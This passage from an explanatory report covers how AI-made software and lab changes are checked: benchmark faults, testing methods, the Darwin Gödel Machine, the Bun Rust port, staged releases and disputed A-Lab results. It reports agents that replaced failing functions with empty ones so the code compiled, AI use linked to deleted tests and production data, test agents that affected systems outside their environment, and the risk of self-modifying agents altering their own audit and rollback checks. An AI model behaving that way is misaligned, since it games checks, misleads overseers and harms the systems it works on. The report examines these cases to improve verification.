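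This second audit also looked for lax tests, which an incomplete fix could pass. These were the engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. The engineers were also more likely than the agent-assisted review to find several faults in one task, which may be why OpenAI regards the agents' labels as conservative.

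The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to explain if so many tasks are broken. If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so the top model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Using the lower count of broken tasks, the figure is at least 7.7%. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes, and in others the model may have guessed an unstated detail or remembered the original fix. Anyone who adopts a change to a coding agent because its score rose can't tell from the score whether the agent programs better or only gets more of these passes.

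### Ways to find what the tests miss

One remedy is to generate more inputs than a person would think of. A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes, which are easy to recognise without an oracle. It works well for code that reads files, where a malformed input should never crash the program, but it misses a wrong price that doesn't cause a crash. Tools can also generate ordinary tests by recording the program's current outputs and checking that later versions produce the same ones. If the program currently returns a price of −5 euros, those tests record it as correct.

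A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input, rather than individual expected answers. For the voucher function, the rule might be that the amount due is never negative and never more than the price. A tool then tries hundreds of prices, and any price below ten euros with a voucher exposes the fault. Such rules are easier to write than a long list of answers, but they tend to be incomplete. A function that always returns zero satisfies this one, even though it would let every customer pay nothing.

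Comparing a new version with the old one avoids the oracle problem when a change isn't meant to affect the output. The shop can run 100,000 past orders through both versions of its payment code and list every order where they charge different amounts. If the agent only meant to make the code faster, every difference is a fault. If it meant to change some of the charges, someone has to decide which differences the shop wanted. Mistakes that both versions share won't appear on the list.

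Mutation testing finds out how good the tests are. A tool makes small deliberate faults in the program, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If at least one test fails, testers say that the tests have killed the mutant. The mutation score is

killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original for every input, so that no test could ever kill it.

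Suppose the shop's code now returns `price - discount` if `price > discount` and 0 otherwise, but the shop still has only its two tests with 50-euro orders. A mutant that adds the discount charges 60 euros for the order with the voucher, so the first test kills it. A mutant that returns 1 in place of the final 0 survives because neither test has an order priced at or below the discount, so the programmer knows to add one. Changing `>` to `>=` also produces a mutant that survives, but it is equivalent to the original code, since a price equal to the discount gives zero either way. If a tool makes 25 mutants, 5 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 18, the mutation score is 18/20, or 90%.

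With 1,000 mutants and a suite that runs for five minutes, mutation testing takes about 83 hours on one machine unless the tool skips irrelevant tests. A person often has to work out which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original code. Mutation testing also alters only code that exists. If the programmer forgot that vouchers expire, there is no line about expiry to alter, and a suite can score 100% without testing an expired voucher.

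Formal proof covers every input and all 1,024 paths. A programmer writes down precisely what the code should do, and a proof checker confirms that the code always does it. A proof could establish that the amount due always lies between zero and the price, but a function that always returns zero would also meet that requirement. The hard part is writing a complete specification instead of choosing test cases, and the proof also assumes that the compiler and hardware work as described. An agent that had to prove its own changes useful, like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, would need a specification of usefulness, and nobody knows how to write one that a proof checker could use for a general coding assistant.

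### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that edits its own code, judges changes by benchmark scores, whereas the original Gödel machine would have required a proof. In each round, it picks a parent from its archive of coding agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and chooses something to improve, often a task that the parent failed. A separate reasoning model reads the record of the failure, including the results of the hidden tests, and proposes an improvement that should be useful in general. A coding agent, normally the parent, then makes the change. The new version attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 60 if it does well enough on SWE-bench Verified, and 200 if it is among the strongest.

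This process tests the edit to the agent's code only indirectly, through patches that the edited agent writes for other people's projects. The agent's score is the share of patches that pass, so faults in SWE-bench Verified affect it. A test that fails every correct patch lowers the scores of both parent and child, so it has little effect on the comparison between them unless the edit makes the agent better at guessing the names that the tests require.

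*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses the system's public logs to examine what the edits did. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6, out of 58 that both versions had tried. Some of these changes are due to chance, since each agent was scored only once and its results can vary between attempts. The average net gain was 1.1 percentage points, a figure that hides most of the repairs and breakages. A rule against breaking any task would have rejected nearly all the edits, including those that later versions built on.

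The logs also contain little evidence that the edits fixed the failures that prompted them. The system draws the failed task at random, so He could compare the repair rate for that task with the rate for the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that the reasoning model had read about, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of task made no difference. The test had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of ten percentage points for the chosen task, but it could have missed a small one. An edit that fixed a cause common to all the failures would also show no advantage in this comparison, even if it was very useful.

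The best agent in the main run nevertheless reached 50% on its SWE-bench tasks. A variant that always continued from the latest working version, whatever its score, started at 20% and never got above 23.3% in 80 rounds. He then simulated the main run with edits that had no effect on average, though individual edits helped or harmed about as much as the real ones seem to have. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%. Some of the simulated edits did improve the agent, and the system kept them, so this rise differs from the pure luck that Chen and colleagues calculated. But selection alone could explain the improvement, even if the agent didn't understand its failures. The simulation's inputs came from the same logs, so the match shows only that this explanation is possible. The paper is also a preprint by a single author.

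In separate experiments by He, small language models revised their own instructions. Showing a model a particular failure could help it fix that failure. For one model, feedback on the failure itself raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points compared with feedback on a similar failure. But fixing the failure didn't reliably improve results on held-out questions.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

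Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Rust's compiler rejects code containing many of the memory errors that Zig's compiler allows. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the account comes from an interested party, though it describes many of the faults in detail.

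The existing test suite was the main check. Bun's programmers had written it in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, to test Bun from the outside, so it could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. The old program in effect served as an oracle, or standard of correct behaviour, for the new one. Sumner had asked the agents to keep the old program's structure and behaviour and leave improvements for later.

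The tests couldn't run until about 16,000 compiler errors were fixed, and up to 64 copies of the model worked on them at once. At one point the copies responded to the instruction "get it to compile" by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which also compiled. Sumner noticed and told the agents reviewing the code to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of explanation.

At least two of these reviewers checked each change. They were also copies of Claude, but they saw only the edit, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to find out why it was wrong. One found code that gave another library a block of memory to close later but released the block immediately, so the library would have used freed memory. The code compiled and looked reasonable. The reviewers could still share the writers' blind spots. Sumner also read a lot of the code himself, alongside the original.

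The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. When the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and merged the new code into the project. He reports that nobody had deleted or skipped a test.

The port had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a step that registers files for live reloading was inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch bugs. Zig runs the step in every build, but the similar-looking Rust command is left out of the build that users receive, along with the step inside it. Live reloading therefore worked in the developers' own builds but failed for some users.

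Another fault made Bun crash when it read a certain kind of text file with an odd number of bytes. The old version had ignored the last byte. A third came from a placeholder that an agent had left in the code. It lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The translation had also copied an old counting mistake from the Zig code, and users could run into it once the limit was lower. In a fourth case, Bun printed a stray letter after the names of some packages.

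A test could have caught any of these, but only with a particular input, such as a project with several hundred thousand file names. Bun's programmers had little reason to write such tests while the program was in Zig. The suite had been good at catching the mistakes they used to make, but the agents' translation introduced different ones.

One test also failed because the new version could read a more deeply nested file. The test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and was written to pass only if Bun returned an error. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully.

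Sumner's team has since added fuzzers that run around the clock. By July they had tried about 100 billion inputs and led to around 15 proposed fixes. The notes for version 1.4 (Bun, 2026) also list 1,517 additional tests from Node.js, an older program that does much the same job. These tests are useful as an oracle because other people wrote them for Node.js, whose behavior Bun aims to match.

Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, reports results from a script meant to reproduce a memory leak, run on both versions. The old version exceeded the script's limit of 900 mebibytes (about 940 million bytes) after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version stayed at or below about 118 mebibytes through all 4,096. According to Sumner, the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs reproducible in the last Zig release.

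Nineteen regressions in half a million lines may be a good result, but there is nothing to compare it with. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year for the same job, and nobody knows how many faults they would have introduced. Faults in smaller changes to Bun also get past its tests. Version 1.4.1 introduced a fault that stopped programs that used Elysia, a popular web framework, from loading, and Bun (2026) fixed it in the next release.

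The number of known faults also depends on how many people have used the program and for how long. Sumner merged the port on 14 May but held back the numbered release until 20 August. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had been running on the port since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of the tool.

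## When can a software change be undone?

Bun's early run inside Claude Code let its developers look for faults while most users still had the old version. Online services use similar staged releases for everyday changes, usually over hours or days. A company gives the new version to a few users, compares its results with the old version's, and widens the release only if the measurements stay acceptable. Otherwise it restores the old version. This works well for faults that appear quickly and have no lasting effects.

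### From copied requests to every customer

Suppose an agent has rewritten the online shop's payment routine and the new version has passed its tests. The shop first sends the new version a copy of each live request, while the old version keeps answering customers. Engineers call these copies shadow traffic. The shop compares the two versions' answers and discards the new one's. Shadow traffic tests the new version under the current load and on current odd inputs, which a replay of past orders can't do. But the new version has to use a dummy payment provider, or it will charge customers a second time. Shadow traffic also can't show how customers would react to a change, because they never see the new version's answers.

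Next, the new version serves a small random group, perhaps 1% of customers. Each customer stays in the same group, because switching versions halfway through an order might cause errors that neither version causes alone. The other 99% use the old version at the same time, so the comparison stays fair even if the payment provider has problems. If all goes well, the shop widens the release to 5%, then 25%, then everyone, and waits at each stage.

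Meanwhile a monitoring program counts failed requests, slow responses and completed orders. If a count crosses its limit, the program sends every customer back to the old version without waiting for a person. This automatic rollback can take less than a minute if the old version is still running. The program counts completed orders because a wrong answer doesn't always register as an error. For example, a duplicate check that wrongly blocks a second instalment may show the customer a message that the order is already paid, and the server will log the request as a success.

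### How small a fault can monitoring detect?

Suppose 0.1% of requests fail under the old version. If the new version fails at the same rate, about 100 of 100,000 requests will fail, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 10. If its failure rate is 0.13%, about 130 will fail, three standard deviations above the expected 100.

A rule that rolls back at 130 failures would reject an equally good version about once in 440 checks. It would also miss a true rise to 0.13% nearly half the time, because the count would average 130 and is almost as likely to fall below that as above it. The rise is much easier to detect with 400,000 requests. Three standard deviations above normal is then 460 failures, and a version with the higher rate averages 520, so the rule catches it more than 99% of the time.

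For a normal failure rate p and a rise of d, the expected number of extra failures in n requests is nd, and the standard deviation is about √(np). The extra failures reach three standard deviations when n = 9p/d². A rise one tenth the size therefore takes a hundred times as many requests to detect. For a shop that handles a million requests a day, the formula gives these figures:

| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests needed | Time with 1% of customers | Time with all customers |
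|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,000 | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 0.13% | 100,000 | 10 days | 2.4 hours |
| 0.11% | 900,000 | 90 days | 22 hours |
| 0.1001% | 9 billion | About 2,500 years | About 25 years |

The last row shows a fault that affects one request in a million. There is a 90% chance that it won't occur in the first 100,000 requests, and the shop needs about three million requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After the full release, it will affect about one customer a day without visibly changing the total.

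Engineers can still find such a fault if it leaves a distinctive trace. One crash with an error message that the old version never produced is worth investigating, even if the total number of failures is low. Counting failures separately for each kind of request also helps. If payments in one currency make up 0.02% of requests and all of them fail, the total number of failures rises from about 100 to about 120, which could be chance. A separate count for that currency would show that all twenty payments failed, which could not be chance.

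However, checking more counts produces more false alarms. A program that checks 20 independent counts every hour, each with the three-standard-deviation limit, will raise about one false alarm a day. Each false alarm either rejects a harmless change or makes engineers less likely to believe the next alarm.

### Faults that appear too late

Some faults, such as slow resource leaks, cause no failures during the release and so go unnoticed. If a server has 4 gigabytes of spare memory and loses a kilobyte on each request, it will crash after four million requests. That takes 400 days at 1% of the shop's traffic and four days at full traffic. Frequent releases can hide the leak for longer, because each one restarts the server and clears its memory. The server may then crash during a holiday week, when nobody releases anything.

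Data corruption can stay hidden for just as long. The new payment routine might charge the right amount but store it without the cents. Neither customers nor the monitoring program would detect the error until the shop calculated a refund from the stored amount weeks later. By then the shop would have thousands of wrong records mixed with correct ones.

Security flaws usually cause no failures until someone exploits them, and a flaw could even look like an improvement during a staged release. Code that skips the check on a website's identity, as in the Hyperagents experiment, may have a lower failure rate because it connects to sites that the old code would have refused.

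Code that is hard to maintain also works normally. Later changes to it take longer or break more, but by the time this happens, other code may depend on it.

### What the old version doesn't bring back

Rollback restores the old program but not the data that the faulty version changed. If a new version of a shop's software deletes customers' saved addresses at three in the afternoon, the old version will start without them. The shop can restore its midnight backup, but that also erases fifteen hours of orders. Many databases keep a log of every change, which engineers can replay onto the backup up to the moment before the deletion. They then have to decide which later changes to keep.

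An agent with direct access to a live database can delete data without releasing any code, so a staged release doesn't protect against this. In the foreword to *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, the programmer and author Gene Kim writes that he has seen the use of AI lead to silently deleted tests and even deleted production data (data that a live service depends on). A backup helps only if it is recent, someone has checked that it can be restored, and the agent can't delete it too.

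Other effects lie outside the company's systems. The shop can't unsend an email telling 5,000 customers that their orders are cancelled; it can only send a correction. It can refund a double charge, but the customer's bank may already have charged an overdraft fee. Tests can also have outside effects if the test environment isn't contained. In 2026, AI agents under test affected systems beyond the ones set up for them.

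Changes to a database's structure can make a rollback fail. Suppose the new version splits the column that holds each customer's name into a first name and a last name, and deletes the original. After a rollback, the old program looks for the original column and crashes. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute* notes that an agent repairing a live system may recommend going back to the previous version, which can cause further trouble if the update also changed a database.

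Engineers avoid this by splitting the change into steps. They first add the two new columns and leave the old one in place. A new version of the program then writes names to both the old and new columns, while a separate job fills in the new columns for existing customers. Next, the program starts reading from the new columns but keeps writing to the old one. Up to this point, the shop can return to the original program without losing any names. The engineers stop writing to the old column and delete it only after the new version has run for some weeks. This last step is the hard one to reverse, and they take it when they know the most about the change. If an agent makes the whole change in one edit, the edit may pass the same tests but leave the shop unable to return to the original program without losing names.

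### Memories and skills from a faulty version

Undoing a change may also leave behind what AI agents learned from the faulty version while it was running. Suppose the faulty duplicate check blocks second instalments for a week. The shop's customer-service agent detects the failures and records in its memory that instalment payments are unreliable. It builds a reusable routine that steers customers towards paying in full, and a second agent copies the routine. The engineers restore the old payment code and instalments work again, but both agents keep discouraging customers from using them.

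Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey 683 papers on agents that keep and reuse what they learn. They distinguish stopping a harmful event from repairing its cause, and note that success is harder to prove for a repair than for an attack. An attack needs only one working route, while a repair has to deal with every place from which the bad lesson could influence a later decision, including memories that have not been retrieved for months. They found plenty of work on keeping bad information out and containing it locally, but little evidence on repairing what agents had derived from it.

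To trace these descendants, the shop needs a record of where each memory and routine came from. If every item lists the items it was based on and the software version running at the time, a program can start from the faulty version and follow the links forward. It would find the note about instalments, then the routine, then the second agent's copy. A link will be missing wherever an agent rewrites something in its own words without recording the source.

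How to repair a descendant depends on what it is. A summary of 40 conversations may include three from the bad week. Deleting the summary loses what the agent learned from the other 37, so it is better to rewrite it without those three, which requires the original conversations. If the shop has trained a model on the summary, nobody can simply subtract its effect from the model's parameters. The safest course is to go back to a copy saved before the training and retrain it on clean data.

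Alternatively, the shop can save the agent's code, memories and routines together and restore them all to how they were the day before the fault. This removes descendants inside the agent that the links miss, but it also erases everything useful the agent has learned since, and it doesn't remove copies held by other agents. The longer the fault goes unnoticed, the more the agent loses.

Chen, Feng and colleagues want researchers to test repairs by letting the agent resume learning and checking whether the bad influence returns. Pu and colleagues add that an agent that can revise its own improvement procedure may also alter the procedures for auditing and rollback. The saved copies and the program that restores them therefore need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

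### What a flat revert rate can show

If AI tools were filling software with bad changes, one might expect programmers to undo more of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the data to check this at one company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that others can review before they take effect, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year.

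Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI use doesn't explain all of this increase. When the researchers compared each developer's output at different times and allowed for company-wide changes, they estimated that AI use was associated with about 1.46 times as many pull requests, though developers chose when to start using AI. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

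The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because developers would probably have reverted a larger share of changes if the new ones had often broken the product in obvious ways.

But people revert only some faulty changes. The revert rate is the share of changes that are faulty, times the share of those faults that people notice, times the share of noticed faults that they fix by reverting. If 4% of changes are faulty, and people notice half of the faults and revert half of the ones they notice, the revert rate is 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of the faults but still revert half of those, the rate is still 1%.

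There is some reason to worry that faults will go unnoticed. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. People now read a smaller share of the code closely, which may make later faults harder to trace.

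Programmers also fix many faults by writing a correction instead of reverting the change, especially if other code or data already depends on it. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. But the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files, and they acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability.

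DORA's measures of instability better reflect what happens after release. Its change fail rate is the share of releases that must be rolled back or fixed immediately. Its rework rate is the share of releases that were unplanned and made necessary by an incident. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, people who relied more on AI reported faster delivery and better code, but also more instability. The 2024 survey also linked AI to instability, but to slower delivery.

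The two results are compatible because a quick correction counts towards DORA's change fail rate but not as a revert, so instability can rise while the revert rate stays flat. He and colleagues used the records of one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. DORA covers far more organisations, but it relies on what people report about their own work at a single time, so it can't establish that AI caused the instability. For example, teams under pressure to deliver quickly might both use more AI and break more things.

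Records from software vendors agree with DORA's findings but show larger numbers. Faros reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in data from 22,000 developers. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) finds that AI-driven changes break more often and take longer to fix. Both companies gain if customers worry about instability, because Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work and CircleCI sells tools for automated testing and release.

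DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats early instability as a temporary cost that organisations should budget for while testing and approval catch up with the volume of code. The report's sample calculator assumes for planning purposes that the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI (InfoQ, 2026). The number of failures also depends on the number of releases. A team that makes 100 releases a month at a 5% fail rate would have five failures, which would rise to twelve if it made 200 releases at 6%.

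Whether twelve failures are worse than five depends on how well the team can recover from them. The 2025 survey found that organisations with good internal platforms, the shared tools their developers use to build and release software, performed better despite more instability. In its corrected text, DORA suggests that these platforms make recovery quick and easy, so teams take more risks. Spotify also changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response to an increase in code changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

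## How do laboratory experiments check changes proposed by AI?

Laboratories can't compare two versions of an experiment under identical conditions, as programmers can when they run two versions of a program on the same inputs from the same starting state. Each trial uses up material, and reagents and instruments vary slightly from day to day. Experimenters have to design the comparison so that nobody mistakes these differences for an effect of the proposed change.

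### From a computed score to a second laboratory

Researchers can check a change to a protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, using four kinds of feedback. A computed score comes from a program that compares the proposed change with stored data or patterns learned from that data. A simulation calculates what should happen, usually from the laws of physics. A physical measurement records what happened to a particular sample. In an independent replication, other people repeat the experiment with their own materials and equipment.

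*Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that trained a model on the results of earlier simulations and used it to screen a long list of possible crystals. The electricity cost $2.50 per compound identified, while a physics simulation of a single crystal often takes days. The team then picked six candidates to make and reported one new crystal.

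| Feedback | Time and cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Usually seconds, and cents or a few dollars | Whether the stored data cover this case |
| Simulation | Often days per crystal | Whether the calculation includes everything that matters |
| Physical measurement | Hours to days per sample, plus materials | Whether chance, the instrument or the batch produced the result |
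| Independent replication | Weeks to years, plus a second team | Whether both teams share a faulty method |

Computed scores also help people choose which AI system should propose the changes. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes LabWorkBench, a test of whether a model can link changes in real protocols to their experimental outcomes. GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, scored 63.2%, and the general model GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. OpenAI keeps the test data private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but outsiders can't check them. A model that is right 63% of the time is still wrong often enough that laboratories need to test its suggestions.

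### Testing one changed protocol

An AI agent might propose using a quarter more magnesium in its laboratory's protein-making mix. The new mix yields 12 units of protein on Tuesday, whereas the old mix yielded 10 last month. The extra magnesium is only one of several possible explanations for the higher yield.

A new mix may appear to make more protein than the old one only because the instrument has drifted. Many laboratories measure protein by how brightly it glows, and the detector may read higher than it did a month ago. The laboratory can rule this out with a concurrent control, which means making the old mix again and measuring it on the same day as the new one. If the detector reads 20% high that day, it does so for both mixes.

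A difference between mixes could also be due to chance, so experimenters use replicates, or repeated trials of each mix. For the same number of wells, more separate preparations give a more precise average. Suppose separately prepared mixes vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and wells filled from the same preparation vary by 0.5. Ten wells from one preparation give an average with a standard error of √(1² + 0.5²/10), or about 1.01, so the extra wells add very little precision. Five preparations with two wells each give a standard error of √(1²/5 + 0.5²/10), or about 0.47.

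Position on the plate is another possible cause, since wells at the edge or on a warmer side may give different yields. With randomised positions, this effect still adds scatter to both mixes but doesn't favour one.

People also tend to find what they expect. Even when a detector takes the readings, someone has to decide which wells to exclude because of an air bubble, and a person who expects the magnesium to help may look harder for bubbles in the new mix's low readings. In a blinded measurement, the samples are coded so that whoever judges them doesn't know which mix is which. Blinding is just as necessary when an agent analyses the data from its own proposal, since it could try several ways of subtracting the background glow and keep the one that gives the largest difference. The laboratory can prevent this by deciding on the exclusions and the analysis before anyone matches the codes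 to the mixes.

All these wells still share one bottle of cell extract, the liquid that contains the protein-making machinery. If that bottle was short of magnesium, the extra magnesium only made up for the shortage, and the new mix may do worse with the next bottle. Neither random positions nor blinding can reveal such a batch effect. The laboratory has to repeat the comparison with a fresh batch, preferably with several.

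A second laboratory would also have different water, equipment and staff habits. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Dairaghi that much of the human intuition behind a synthesis goes unrecorded. A robot helps because it follows the written steps consistently and can record every failure, but if its pipette is badly calibrated, it will keep repeating the same error.

### The best of fifty useless protocols

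Suppose the agent proposes fifty new mixes, none better than the old one. Each has a true yield of 10, and the laboratory measures each with a standard error of 1. About half will score above 10. The highest of fifty normally distributed errors averages 2.25 standard errors, so the highest-scoring mix will appear to yield about 12.2. Randomising and blinding the measurements does not prevent this overestimate, because it comes from choosing the mix for its high score.

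When a laboratory tests several mixes proposed by AI and picks the one with the highest score, luck may have inflated that score. Retesting the mix on new material corrects for this, because the luck doesn't carry over. Suppose the winning mix scored 12.2 and the old one scores 10. If the laboratory makes nine new preparations of each, and each preparation has a standard error of 1, the difference between the averages will have a standard error of √(1/9 + 1/9), or 0.47. A true gain of 2.2 would be clear, while a mix with no real advantage would most likely score within one unit of the old one. The laboratory should leave the original 12.2 out of the new average. If the retest gives 10, averaging the two results equally would show a gain of 1.1 that doesn't exist.

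Picking the highest score also exaggerates real gains. Suppose the true yields of the fifty mixes vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. Measured yields then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12, and the highest is about 12.5 on average. True differences between the mixes account for only 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²), or a fifth, of the variance in measured yields, so the winner's true yield averages about 10.5. The winning mix is usually better than average, but a rerun will show, on average, only a fifth of the improvement first measured.

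### GPT-5's changes to a cloning protocol

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reports that, in a laboratory experiment, GPT-5's revisions to a molecular cloning protocol made cloning 79 times as efficient. Molecular cloning is a routine technique in which scientists join a piece of DNA to a carrier and put it into bacteria, which copy the DNA as they multiply.

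OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes to a protocol, human scientists carried them out and returned the results, and GPT-5 used these to propose the next protocol. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* reports that GPT-5 added two proteins, RecA, which helps matching strands of DNA find each other, and gp32, which binds to single strands. It also changed the timing and temperature of the reaction. The changed protocol was compared with the baseline protocol.

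Picking the luckiest of many attempts is a poor explanation for a 79-fold gain. If GPT-5 had tried fifty protocols that were no better than the baseline, and results typically varied by a factor of two between trials, the best would appear about 2^2.25, or 4.8, times as good as the baseline. For luck to produce a 79-fold gain, results would have to vary by a factor of about seven.

Batch effects are harder to dismiss, because bacteria from different preparations can differ severalfold in how readily they take up DNA. The ratio also depends on the baseline, since a protocol that nobody had tuned for this piece of DNA leaves more room for improvement than one that a specialist laboratory had refined for years. GPT-5 made several changes, so a laboratory would have to run the protocol without each one in turn to learn which of them matter. A scientist who needs only one correct colony and already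 gets fifty from the old protocol gains little from getting thousands.

Luck is a more serious worry in the GPT-5 experiments with Ginkgo Bioworks, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reported 27% more protein per litre. The highest of 36,000 random errors is, on average, a little over four standard errors. If the standard error of a single measurement were 6.5% of the yield, the best of 36,000 mixtures with no real effect would appear about 27% better. Researchers therefore have to estimate the gain from reruns of the chosen mixture, not from its score in the search.

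### What did the A-Lab make?

The most thoroughly disputed results from an automated laboratory come from the A-Lab, which uses robots to make inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

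The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted crystals. For each one, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, held them at that temperature for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. Crystals deflect X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, which produces a series of peaks in the scan. One program estimated which crystals had produced the peaks, and another adjusted a model of those crystals to fit the scan (Rietveld refinement). If the target made up half of the sample or less, an algorithm changed the recipe and the robots tried again.

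The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day. The algorithm found better recipes for nine target materials. For one of them, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, it avoided intermediate products that leave little energy to drive the final reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The A-Lab depended on the programs that read the scans. Their readings determined whether a recipe had worked and were also the evidence that a compound existed. If the programs reported a target that wasn't there, the A-Lab would stop looking for a recipe that made it.

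Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on social media, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University to examine it in full. In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab's team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. In seven cases, the target made up less than half of the sample. They found errors in the analysis of all the other 36 except CaFe₂P₂O₉.

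In 18 of the 36 cases, the model fitted the scan too poorly to prove anything, and it often missed strong peaks. In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted. Three compounds were already in a standard database of known crystals. The most common error, found in 24 cases, concerned how the atoms were arranged. Chemists call a crystal ordered if two metals in it occupy separate positions, and disordered if they share the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, so a predicted crystal can look new when chemists have long known a disordered one with the same composition.

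Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, shows how a scan can distinguish a predicted ordered crystal from a known disordered mixture. The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's scan had none there. The spacing of the atoms also fits a disordered mixture. The repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it measured 4.203, about 26% of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value, as expected for the known mixture, in which a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel.

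An X-ray scan sometimes can't distinguish a new compound from a known one. Tin and antimony atoms differ by a single electron and deflect X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of a compound of lead, tin and antimony have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues chose the disordered version because chemists have known it since the 1980s and it was enough to explain the data.

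The critics blame a one-sided test. An experimenter who looks only for signs of the target will often find them, and must also check whether known compounds could explain the scan. The critics' own evidence is limited because they reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, and they acknowledge that others could improve on their fits. They also did not make the compounds again, so their work is a reanalysis, not a replication.

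Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he posted further data, which he argued confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes the new data as evidence that the samples had the right ingredients, which a disordered crystal would also have. According to Dairaghi, the team said that by "new" it had meant absent from its databases. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was on neither team, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved a high-level publication but that a knowledgeable human still had to determine what the A-Lab had made.

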